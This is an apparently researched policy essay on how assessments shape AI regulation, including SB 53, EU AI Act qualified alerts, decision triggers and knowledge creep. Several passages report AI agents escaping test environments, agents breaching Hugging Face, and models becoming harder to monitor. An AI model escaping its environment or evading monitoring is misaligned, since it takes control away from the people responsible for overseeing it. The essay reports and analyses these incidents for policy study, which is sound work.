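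Supporters can point to a report in June, amendments in July and a law in September. To judge what the report added, we need to know what was in the bill beforehand and which ideas were already around.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 before the final report | SB 53 after July's committee amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes, including contractors | Employees only |
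| Public computing cluster for research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published safety plans | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with a narrower definition |
| Outside audits | Yes | No | Yes, from 2030 | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No | No |
| New state board | Yes | No | No | No |

SB 1047 contained most of the main ideas before the report did. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes how closely the panel's draft principles echoed the vetoed bill.

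The timing of the July changes is better evidence of influence. Before the final report, SB 53 protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. Three weeks after the report, the bill also required published safety plans and incident reporting. The committee then added audits and annual public summaries of incidents, again citing the panel. Wiener had said in advance that he was watching the panel, so the connection was not drawn only in hindsight.

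The September cuts show the limits of that influence. The committee's September analysis lists more than a dozen ways in which legislators narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. They removed the audits, even though the panel had called independent assessment of AI risks essential. They also removed the protection for contractors, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The attorney general can no longer update the definition of a covered developer. Instead, the state's technology department will recommend changes each year, which the legislature can ignore. According to a CalMatters transcript, a supporter told a hearing that the final amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and others.

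It is harder to say what would have happened if Newsom had never asked for a report. Wiener had already written most of these provisions and might have brought them back anyway. Many AI companies were publishing safety plans voluntarily, so a duty to publish one required little extra of them, and Anthropic supported the bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that New York was considering its own law. All of this made some law in California more likely, with or without the panel.

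The legislature had already passed the much stricter SB 1047, so the report mainly had to influence the governor, who had requested it. It gave him a way to sign a bill on the same subject without seeming to reverse himself, and it made another veto awkward. The bill's supporters understood this. In a letter reproduced in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), they match four parts of the bill to passages of the report, while acknowledging that the report endorsed no legislation. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) also drew attention to the report when Newsom signed the bill.

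All of this could have happened without Newsom learning anything new about AI. Tama found something similar among security commissions, which mostly recommended ideas that others had already proposed. An idea with little support can gain a good deal more when a respected panel with members from both sides endorses it. Li's part in the California report may have helped in this way. People who had opposed SB 1047, as she had, could hardly dismiss her panel as a group of the bill's defenders.

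The most reasonable conclusion is that the report strongly influenced the contents of SB 53 and probably made Newsom more likely to sign it in 2025. There is much less evidence that California would never have passed an AI safety law without the report. Drafts and emails from the governor's office could clarify the report's effect, especially any record of what he was prepared to sign in the spring of 2025.

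After legislators dropped the compulsory audit, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary system in which independent organisations assess AI models. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the law puts one of the panel's primary recommendations into effect. McNerney wrote the bill and has an interest in describing it that way, and a voluntary assessment is weaker than a compulsory audit. Still, a review of the panel's influence that ended in September 2025 would have missed this law.

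### A commission that drafted its own legislation

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence went further than the California panel by supplying draft legislative text alongside many of its recommendations. Congress created it in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and its final report of March 2021 ran to more than 700 pages.

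By Tama's three tests, the commission should have struggled, because Congress had set it up, its mandate ranged from microchips to recruitment, and no AI disaster had occurred. But Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, which gave the commission a regular opportunity to get recommendations into law. The commission issued recommendations in batches during 2020 instead of holding them all for the final report, so legislators had some of them in time for that year's act.

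Several of the commission's proposals became law within months. The commission had wanted the Pentagon's AI centre to answer to the department's top leadership, and the act placed it under the deputy secretary of defence. The act also authorised a senior steering committee on emerging technology, which the commission had proposed.

A separate commission on cybersecurity had even more success with the same act, which contained 25 of the commission's recommendations, according to Good Authority. Two serving members of Congress, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, led that commission, although Tama generally favours members who have left office. Former politicians may find it easier to agree on a report, but serving ones can put its proposals into a bill themselves.

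Draft legislative text removes a step at which recommendations often stall. A congressional aide who reads "improve coordination on new technology" has to decide who should coordinate what, find the relevant statute and write an amendment. With a draft clause, the aide can start by changing a few words. The draft also makes the commission's influence easier to trace, because an investigator can compare the draft with the act. Even if the wording matches, the Pentagon or a committee may already have wanted the change and used the commission's wording for it.

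Drafting did not get every proposal adopted. The commission also proposed a Digital Service Academy, a new university to train technologists for government, but Congress did not create it in either of the next two defence acts. A university needs a campus, staff and money every year, while moving an existing office up the hierarchy costs almost nothing. Similarly, American cities were much more willing to reword a letter they already sent than to keep sending a new one.

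Making adoption this easy has risks. Legislators who receive finished text may spend less time asking whether it is a good idea, and a commission whose members run technology companies may write clauses that suit those companies. An office that offers options without recommending any avoids these risks but leaves legislators with more of the work.

### When the advice is to wait

The assessments discussed so far led governments to act, but an assessment can also advise against immediate restrictions. President Biden's executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to study open-weight models and report within 270 days. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration wrote the report. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting such models at that point, but it did not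 rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence on the risks and be ready to act.

If officials followed the advice not to restrict open models, an observer would see no new restrictions, just as if officials had ignored the report. Suppose 20 of 100 similar governments would have restricted open models without the advice, and only 5 do so with it. Ninety-five governments then impose no restrictions, but the advice changed the decision in only 15 of them. An observer looking at any one of the 95 could not tell whether it was among those 15.

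Advice to wait is also easier to follow. It needs no bill, budget or legislative champion, and it pleases the companies that would have faced restrictions. Only two of the four conditions still matter: an official must have the power to restrict, and there must be a real prospect of restriction. If nobody in government was seriously planning to restrict open models, the report did not prevent restrictions, even if its advice closely matched what happened.

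An investigator would therefore look for a restriction that officials drafted and then dropped. The closest public evidence is a Commerce Department export rule from January 2025, which controlled the most advanced closed models but exempted open ones. The exemption is consistent with the advice, but US export controls have generally not covered published software, so officials might have included it anyway. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, and by July its policy was to encourage open models, which is enough to explain why there have been no restrictions since.

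Bommasani and colleagues write that several people who commented on California's draft called the report a key starting point for policy on open models. They left open models out of their own report.

The second half of the advice is easier to check, because monitoring requires staff, tests and money. Commerce's AI testing centre has since examined DeepSeek's open-weight models, which is roughly the kind of work the 2024 report called for. But the centre had other reasons to test Chinese models, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the report may not have prompted the tests. If officials cite the report as a reason not to restrict open models while nobody collects the evidence it asked for, they have followed only the cheaper half of its advice. Setting a date for a second review, or a test result that would reopen the question, would make the monitoring harder to neglect.

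## Rules that oblige governments to act on or answer an assessment

A *decision trigger* is a rule that obliges a government to act on an assessment, or answer it, when stated conditions are met, such as a date or a test result that reopens a question. Most assessors have to wait until a decision is due or hope for a crisis, but a trigger schedules the decision in advance. Triggers can't create political will, though, and most leave officials free to reject the assessor's advice.

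### Five kinds of trigger

The table runs roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Trigger | What goes in | Who must act | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | A finished report | The sponsor, who releases it | Publish late, black out the awkward parts, or ask for a spoken briefing instead |
| Duty to reply by a deadline | Recommendations to a named body | That body, which answers each one | Reply that the recommendation is "noted" or "accepted in principle" |
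| Scheduled review | A new assessment on a fixed cycle | Whoever sets the rules, after considering the findings | Consider them and change nothing |
| Pause until an assessment is done | A halted activity and a list of questions | Officials, before the activity can restart | Grant exemptions, or hurry the assessment |
| Threshold that starts a legal process | A measurement | A regulator, once the result crosses the line | Keep the result just below the line, or don't measure |

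A duty to publish works by letting journalists and opposition politicians use a report that its sponsor would rather ignore. Such a duty would have made it harder for officials to silence CAISI, the American testing centre.

Some laws require officials to answer a recommendation but leave them free to reject it. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other accidents but can't make safety rules. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary has 90 days by law to state in writing whether the department will carry it out fully, partly or not at all, and must give reasons for any refusal.

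The order in the table is only a rough guide. A pause with many exemptions may achieve less than a duty to reply if a legislature enforces that duty.

### The Montreal Protocol's regular reviews

In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer had thinned badly over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Industrialised countries promised to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. The negotiators didn't know whether that would be enough, so they wrote a review into the treaty.

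Article 6 requires members to reassess the controls at least every four years, using current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene expert panels at least a year beforehand, and the panels have a year to report. Today one panel covers the state of the ozone layer, another covers the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and a third covers the alternatives to the chemicals and what those alternatives cost.

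Once the panels have reported, the members can tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus first. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The new limit binds every member, including those that voted against it, normally six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical is slower because countries have to ratify the change.

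The first panels reported in 1989. In 1990 the members agreed to end industrialised countries' use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. In 2007 they agreed to phase out HCFCs, CFC substitutes that do less damage to ozone, a decade earlier than planned.

Governments might well have strengthened the treaty in 1990 even without a review clause. In March 1988, before any of the panels had met, a team led by NASA reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere. Later that month DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it would stop making them.

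The clause did make the controls easier to tighten. The experts had already reported, the meeting was already scheduled, and delegates could change a date without asking dozens of parliaments to ratify a new treaty. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the policy scholar Edward Parson gives much of the credit to the panels on technology. Their members included engineers from companies that used the chemicals. These engineers could tell delegates which uses could end and how soon, which gave them a workable proposal as well as a deadline.

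Members could still weaken the result through exemptions. Industrialised countries were due to stop using the pesticide methyl bromide in 2005, but the treaty exempted "critical uses", and some American strawberry growers were still using it about ten years later.

A review like this could suit AI in one respect, because a few companies make the most capable models, just as a few made CFCs. But treaty members could measure a chemical in tonnes and agree to halve the amount, while nobody has an equivalent unit for the danger of an AI model.

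### The pause on gain-of-function research

*Gain-of-function* research gives a virus or other organism a new ability, often to learn what it might do in nature. In 2011 two research teams caused an uproar when it emerged that they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. A series of accidents at US government laboratories in summer 2014 revived the argument over whether such experiments were worth the risk.

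On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier, or easier for mammals to catch through the air. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, and officials promised to study the risks and benefits first.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired a consulting company, Gryphon Scientific, which delivered a final assessment of more than 1,000 pages in 2016. Gryphon had too little data on human error in laboratories to estimate directly how often a virus would escape, so it compared the altered viruses with the natural strains that laboratories already handled. Most of the experiments added little risk by that standard, but a few, such as making a coronavirus spread more easily, could make a pandemic considerably more likely after an accident.

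The government's biosecurity advisory board used Gryphon's work in its own report that May and recommended extra review for only a small subset of experiments. White House guidance followed in January 2017. On 19 December 2017 the health department adopted a framework for reviewing proposals for such experiments, and NIH lifted the pause.

In 2013, before Gryphon's assessment, the health department wrote rules for funding H5N1 experiments. These rules show what the department was already willing to do, so Gryphon does not deserve credit for the whole framework.

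| Feature of the 2017 framework | Earliest clear source |
|---|---|
| The department reviews risky proposals before funding them | 2013 rules |
| Researchers must have no safer way to answer the question | 2013 rules |
| The laboratory must be able to manage the risks | 2013 rules |
| The framework covers any pathogen likely to spread widely and cause severe disease, not just named viruses | Advisory board's 2016 report, which drew on Gryphon |
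| The experiment must be ethically justifiable | Advisory board's 2016 report, which drew on a separate ethics paper |

Most of the eight criteria for approving a project had a close counterpart in 2013. The assessment therefore seems to have affected which experiments needed a review much more than how reviewers would judge them. It was not the only influence on which experiments needed one, since some virologists had argued from the start that officials were treating safe and dangerous experiments alike. Gryphon gave the board evidence for a narrow definition, but the department would probably have had some kind of review without the assessment.

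The pause may have done more than the assessment to produce a decision. Virologists who had lost their funding kept asking when they could start again, so officials could not ignore the report. NIH weakened that pressure by letting ten of the 21 affected projects continue.

The process was also slow. The pause lasted 38 months, although the final assessment was ready after about 18. Researchers spent the other 20 or so waiting for the government to decide. A pause that ends when officials adopt a policy sets no deadline for them, and the delay burdens researchers rather than the officials responsible for it.

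The new framework applied to experiments that someone could "reasonably anticipate" would create or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. This threshold was easy to stay under. GAO found in January 2023 that the health department had not explained what "reasonably anticipate" meant. Only a handful of projects had gone through the full review by then.

### Qualified alerts under the EU AI Act

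The EU's AI Act lets independent experts formally raise an alarm about an AI model. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 experts, mostly academics, to a scientific panel that advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. None may be employed by a company that provides such models.

The panel's most formal power is the *qualified alert*. Under the text of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk, whose developers have extra duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The preamble,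 reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, presents alerts as a way to catch models with systemic risk that the Commission doesn't know about or that their developers failed to report.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out what happens next:

1. Panel members decide to prepare an alert. They don't need a request from the AI Office.
2. At least half of the panel plus one, or 31 of the 60 members, vote to issue it.
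3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.
4. If it decides against, it closes the alert. If it goes ahead, it first informs the board of national representatives, and three panel members advise on the measures.

The first step partly answers the worry about agenda skew, because no sponsor has to approve the topic. Serious measures could also follow. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

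But in practice an alert only obliges the AI Office to reach a decision by a deadline, because under Article 90 the Commission "may" use its powers. The regulation doesn't require the office to give reasons when it closes an alert, though it does when the office refuses the panel's request for a company's documents. It also requires regular reports to the national representatives about those requests, but not about closed alerts.

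The AI Office can also push back the two-week deadline by asking for more evidence, because the two weeks run from the day the alert is complete. If the panel sends an alert on 1 March, the office asks for more evidence on 14 March, and the panel answers on 1 April, the office has until 15 April. The missing evidence may be something only the developer has. To get it, the panel would need at least 20 of its 60 members to authorise a request, which then goes to the AI Office for approval. The office could therefore ask for evidence that the panel can't get without the office's help.

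No qualified alert had become public by early December 2026, but one could exist, because the regulation doesn't clearly require anyone to publish them. The panel's known influence on enforcement came through ordinary advice. After the AI agent breakouts that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

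On 9 October, after the first requests had gone out, the panel held a special meeting about the breakouts. It then contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to explain every case in which a model got out of its test environment, say whether the EU was affected, and describe what they had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

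The dates suggest that the panel influenced the content of the AI Office's questions but not its decision to ask them, and that an alert adds little when officials already want to act. The real test of an alert would be a case in which most of the panel sees a danger but the AI Office would prefer not to act. The office could then close the alert without explanation, and the duty of confidentiality might keep some panel members from complaining in public.

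Staffing and a possible research exemption could also limit the response to alerts. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Several alerts at once could overwhelm a unit of that size. Some lawyers also told Euronews that the Act exempts research, which would put models still in testing out of reach. If they're right, the Commission might have no power to act on even a well-argued alert from the panel about an agent that escaped during a test.

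### American proposals

In early December 2026, no US law obliged the federal government to act on the result of an AI test. The nearest arrangement was the accord between the White House and six companies. On 3 December the two sides set deadlines for it, including one at the end of the month for the companies to hire outside safety auditors, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Reviews by company boards and standards for controlling models were due in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

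The accord is nonbinding, and these deadlines apply to the companies. If an auditor finds in February that a model is dangerous, the announced deadlines don't commit the government to do anything about it.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that go further: the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of Congress; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. A Senate draft in September combined a similar blocking power with a duty of care for AI companies, but it would have overridden state AI laws such as California's SB 53 (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe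 models*).

The MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. This in effect pauses each model until an assessment is done. If a regulator only has the power to block a release, the model goes out unless the regulator steps in, which it may not be obliged to do.

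The difference between licensing and blocking rules matters most when the regulator is short of staff. Suppose it can test 10 models a year and developers finish 15. A licensing rule would hold back the other five until they are tested, which gives their developers a strong reason to ask Congress to hire more testers. If the regulator only had the power to block models, those five would be released untested, perhaps without anybody noticing. Licensing therefore makes the assessment harder to ignore, but it also pressures testers to approve models quickly and delays safe models along with dangerous ones.

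None of these bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Their chances may improve then, because Democrats won both chambers in November, partly over voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. A president who opposes a licensing system could still veto it.

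### Pressure to stay below the line

When a number has legal consequences, people have a reason to influence it. Under the federal rule on lead in drinking water that applied in 2015, a city had to act if more than a tenth of its samples contained over 15 parts per billion. Flint, Michigan, collected 71 samples that spring, and a tenth of them exceeded 18 parts per billion. State officials had two high samples excluded for technical reasons, which lowered that figure to 11 and put the city officially below the limit while its residents were drinking contaminated water.

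AI tests offer similar opportunities, even without falsified results. Suppose a regulator must review any model that breaks into a simulated water company in more than half of its attempts. A model with a true success rate of 55% should trigger a review, but in a test of 20 attempts it has a 41% chance of succeeding ten times or fewer and avoiding review by luck. If the developer runs the test three times and submits only the lowest score, the chance of avoiding review rises to 79%.

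Requiring the developer to register each test beforehand and pool all 60 attempts would cut that chance to about 26%. Outside tests would also help, as long as the tester doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model. A rule could also set several thresholds with smaller consequences, such as written questions at 30%, an outside test at 40% and a review at 50%. A developer would then gain less by nudging a score from 51% to 49%.

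Experts can also soften a finding. A panel member who would send a company a list of questions may hesitate to vote for an alert that could take its model off the market. The Commission's discretion under Article 90 helps, because the experts need only "reason to suspect" a danger and don't have to decide how to respond. An automatic response would give the alert more force, but it might also stop the panel from ever sending one.

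### Replies that say nothing

A department that has to answer 40 recommendations in 90 days can reply to each one with "we agree and are considering next steps", in which case the duty to respond takes staff time without changing any decisions.

One way to discourage evasive replies is to have another body grade them. The National Transportation Safety Board classifies each response to its recommendations as acceptable or unacceptable, publishes the result, and keeps the recommendation open until the board is satisfied or gives up. The grades don't force anyone to act, but a Secretary asked about a fatal crash would rather not have an "unacceptable" on file for the fix that might have prevented it. Making fewer recommendations also helps, because it is easier to give an evasive answer to one of 40 than to one of four.

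Even a refusal has some value, because it puts the decision-maker's reasons on record. If a minister rejects a 14-day deadline for software repairs because attacks are rare, and attacks then triple, anyone can see that the stated reason no longer holds.

### Evidence that changes faster than the rule

A four-year review cycle suited the ozone layer, which changes over decades. An AI assessment can go out of date within months, as happened to parts of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. But a fixed schedule doesn't prevent earlier reviews. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which writes annual reports, published a separate brief on 21 September about the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) found that stopping this incident is no assurance that people will keep control of more capable systems. The panel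 released the brief as an unedited advance version, giving up some polish for speed. No government has to answer it, however, and a report that triggers no required response can go unanswered however quickly it is published.

Thresholds can also go out of date. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year. A dangerous model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 0.5 × 10²⁵ in three years, half the EU's threshold, and would be just as dangerous. The Commission can amend the threshold without a new law, and the panel can send an alert about a capable model that falls below it. Both safeguards depend on someone knowing that the model exists and how its developer trained it. Uuk describes a November open letter to EU leaders that made a related complaint, that the strictest duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The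 signatories want the EU to be able to check those claims, including claims about computing power.

Making a threshold easy to change is risky because officials can raise it as easily as lower it. Requiring them to publish the assessor's advice before each change would at least make it obvious when they had ignored that advice.

Numerical triggers, like strict standards of proof, also favour risks that are easy to measure. A scheduled review or an alert based on expert suspicion is better suited to a risk with no obvious score, such as a gradual loss of human agency, because either can happen without a measurement.

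## How assessments change thinking before they change policy

Some reports change how officials see a problem, which is called conceptual use. A rule can oblige officials to answer a report by a deadline, but it can't make them think differently. The change may take years, and it can affect decisions the assessor never heard about.

In the hypothetical water test, people with no hacking skills broke into copies of a water company's control systems. Suppose the regulator ignores the result, but a civil servant in another department uses a phrase from the report, "AI-assisted amateurs", in a briefing on threats to public services. Colleagues copy the phrase into their own briefings. A year later, the form on which departments list their risks has a row for amateurs as well as one for hostile states. In the third year, the treasury asks every utility what it spends to defend against amateurs,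 and the utilities request more money. By then nobody cites the water test, and some people who use the phrase have never heard of it.

Here the report supplied a category. A report can also supply a causal explanation, for example that AI has made attacks cheap, so more people attempt them. Officials who believe this will look for ways to make attacks expensive again, while officials who blame careless staff will pay for training.

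### Knowledge creep

Weiss called this gradual process "knowledge creep". In *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980), she described how her team interviewed 155 senior officials in American mental health agencies and asked whether they consciously used social science research when making decisions. Only 7% described a specific use. Half described general uses, such as keeping up with the field, and another 10% said they used research but couldn't say how. Another 22% said they didn't use it consciously but thought it influenced them anyway, and 11% said they never used it.

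Officials had trouble tracing where their ideas came from. One said that television, newspapers, scientific articles and books all overlapped, so it was very difficult to identify the source of a piece of information. When interviewers asked for a study that had been useful, 72% named one, but some just pulled a title off the bookshelf.

Many officials also objected to the word "decision". They advised, drafted, budgeted and attended meetings, and few thought they decided anything. Weiss concluded that research mostly affects what staff take for granted while they do this work, and so influences policies that nobody formally chooses.

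That is plausible, but the interviews are weak evidence for it. An official who doesn't know where an idea came from can't confirm that it came from research. Weiss also noted that observers find much less use of research if they count only cases where it changed what would otherwise have happened, and she preferred a broader view. The broader view makes real influence easier to notice, but it also makes it easier to see influence where there was none.

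### Doubts about how far ideas creep, and which ones

In *The political use of knowledge in the policy process*, Daviter (2015) points out that Weiss herself called knowledge creep a largely descriptive metaphor and admitted that little was known about how it works. She thought decision-makers might take five or ten years, or longer, to respond to consistent evidence. That is discouragingly slow for AI, since ChatGPT did not exist five years ago.

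Daviter also doubts that new ideas spread evenly through a government. Each department handles one part of a problem and tends to dismiss information that doesn't fit its part. Daviter argues that an unwelcome idea gains influence mainly when two organisations compete for control of an issue and one of them can use the idea to support its claim. For example, research linking homelessness to mental illness gives a health department grounds to take over work from the department that pays housing benefits. Daviter calls the result a "knowledge shift", which can happen quickly because the new people in charge bring their own view of the problem.

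Something similar could happen with AI systems that escape human control. The intelligence agencies have a claim to lead the response if officials class an escape as a security threat, but the Federal Trade Commission does if they class it as a defective product. The heads of both jointly lead President Trump's task force, so a PCAST chapter that favours one description could matter a great deal to them. Daviter supports the theory with reasoning and examples but doesn't test it on a set of cases.

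According to AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 article, Weiss warned that invalid generalisations spread in the same way as valid ones, that sensational research can crowd out important work, and that advocates of almost any policy can find some research in circulation to support it. She called this harmful spread of ideas "endarkenment".

Outdated ideas can spread too. For example, a convenient threshold for training compute became the normal way to describe a dangerous model. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a stopgap until the Commerce Department could define something better. California's legislators borrowed the number for SB 1047. They used it again in SB 53, even though President Trump had revoked the order by then and the governor's expert panel had advised against it.

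When people repeat an assessment's main idea from memory, they tend to leave out its date and any caveats, as happened with the Southwood report on mad cow disease.

### How policymakers revise their beliefs

Experiments can measure the first step in this process, when somebody reads a finding and changes their mind. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) recruited 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government officials, and the rest were split almost equally between aid agency staff and researchers.

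Participants considered hypothetical programmes, such as one that pays poor families to keep their children in school, in a place where 90% of children were already enrolled. They assigned probabilities to the effects it might have on enrolment. They then saw the results of two imaginary studies. These results were randomly better or worse than participants had expected, and came with a wide margin of error, a narrow one or none. Finally, participants assigned their probabilities again.

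The researchers could then calculate how much weight, *k*, each person gave the new results:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

Someone who expected a gain of 3 percentage points, saw a result of 5 and moved to 4 had a *k* of one half. An ideal reasoner gives more weight to a precise study and less to a vague one:

*k* = (variance of old belief) ÷ (variance of old belief + variance of study result)

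Participants gave more weight to results that were better than expected. In one comparison, *k* was 0.17 higher for these results (standard error 0.06), which would move the estimate in the example by an extra third of a point. When the researchers kept only people whose *k* was between 0 and 1, the difference fell to 0.08 and could have been due to chance. Only 55% of the estimates of *k* fell in that range, so the answers were very noisy.

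The evidence that participants paid too little attention to margins of error was weaker, since only one of three tests was statistically significant. Vivalt and Coville simulated how both habits would affect someone who read six studies. That person would expect a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 for an ideal reasoner. They would also be too confident, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

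Government officials began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew the studies less well. But the experiment found no clear difference in how the groups revised their beliefs. Their initial differences may therefore come from what each group had read or heard before, roughly as one would expect if ideas spread gradually.

Participants did respond to uncertainty when allocating money. In another part of the experiment, 308 of them divided funds among cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that one person's choice would be carried out. Results that were one point better raised the share for cash transfers by 7 percentage points. Wider margins of error lowered that share by 8 percentage points and raised the share for research by about 6.

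*Training Policy Makers in Econometrics* describes an emerging consensus that policymakers are "highly averse to shifting their beliefs". The people in these experiments did shift theirs, as did the Brazilian mayors whom Hjort and colleagues studied. But few people's careers depend on their view of an imaginary school programme, and an official who has spent two years arguing that AI needs no new rules would probably be harder to persuade.

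Policymakers also care who recommends a programme and where the evidence comes from. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked policymakers to choose between programmes. They would accept an effect on enrolment 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, and 6.4 points smaller if the evidence came from their own country. Few programmes have effects that large. The sample was fairly small, at 156 people according to a World Bank summary. If American officials think the same way about AI, a trusted adviser in Washington may influence them more than a better study from London.

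In these experiments, good news meant that a programme worked. For officials reading about a danger, it would presumably mean that the danger is small. If the same bias applies, they will learn more from a reassuring test than from an alarming one, but neither study tested this. Both studies also measured beliefs immediately, whereas knowledge creep is supposed to take years.

Assessors can present uncertainty in a form people understand. In a follow-up with 877 online workers, Vivalt and Coville found that people judged a study's precision more sensibly when given its sample size than when given an equivalent margin of error. For an AI test, "the model succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts" may therefore convey uncertainty better than "60%, with a confidence interval of 36% to 81%".

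### What American security officials believe about AI

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people who work on American security policy. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Most respondents (87%) had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years.

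Asked for their top three AI threats to national security, 72% of respondents included deliberate misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second, at 51%, and 39% chose the gradual surrender of human agency to AI, a risk that almost none of the state committees had mentioned.

The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%, but a quarter of respondents said 15% or less and another quarter said 75% or more. About one in four gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050.

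These figures don't describe American officials in general. The researchers invited 350 people through their professional networks, so people who worry about AI were probably more likely to be invited and to reply. Respondents also chose threats from a prepared list, so someone who had never thought of "ceding agency" as a separate threat could learn the category from the questionnaire.

The survey's main questions covered people's beliefs, not the sources of those beliefs, but the written answers contain some clues. Many respondents complained that the government lacked technical staff and had to rely on AI companies to explain what the technology could do. One wrote that there was "no independent capacity for evaluation". Several thought this dependence let companies influence policy. Others were sceptical of what companies told them, so relying on companies doesn't always mean believing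 them. Most respondents also used AI tools several times a week and could judge some of the companies' claims for themselves.

Officials may agree on a danger more than specialists do. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a commentator notes that 70% of respondents said AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons. The commentator was surprised that they agreed more than people who build biological AI models or work in laboratories. Security officials may know things about hostile groups that biologists don't, or they may have heard a simplified version of the biologists' debate that left out the disagreements.

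One respondent said of the whole security establishment, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Many of the categories officials now use come from that year.

### From the UK's 2023 papers to later policy

In late October 2023, a week before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published a discussion paper called *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*. It defined "frontier AI" as general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day, and sorted the risks into three groups: harm to society, such as bias and lost jobs; misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons; and loss of control. A companion paper by the Government Office for Science described five scenarios for 2030, from AI that disappoints to AI that advances unpredictably.

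On 1 November, 28 countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through misuse or problems of control, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The discussion paper had acknowledged that many experts thought a loss of control very unlikely, but the governments left this out. Short diplomatic texts have little room for such caveats, so an idea can lose them within a week as it moves from an assessment to a declaration.

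The table shows what happened to the categories in two later British texts, the government's February 2024 plan for regulating AI and the February 2025 announcement of AISI's new remit.

| Risk | Discussion paper, October 2023 | Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | Regulation plan, February 2024 | AISI's remit, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
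| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "autonomy risks" | Not named |
| Bias | Yes | Briefly | Yes | Ruled out as a focus |
| Lost jobs | Yes | No | Yes | Not named |

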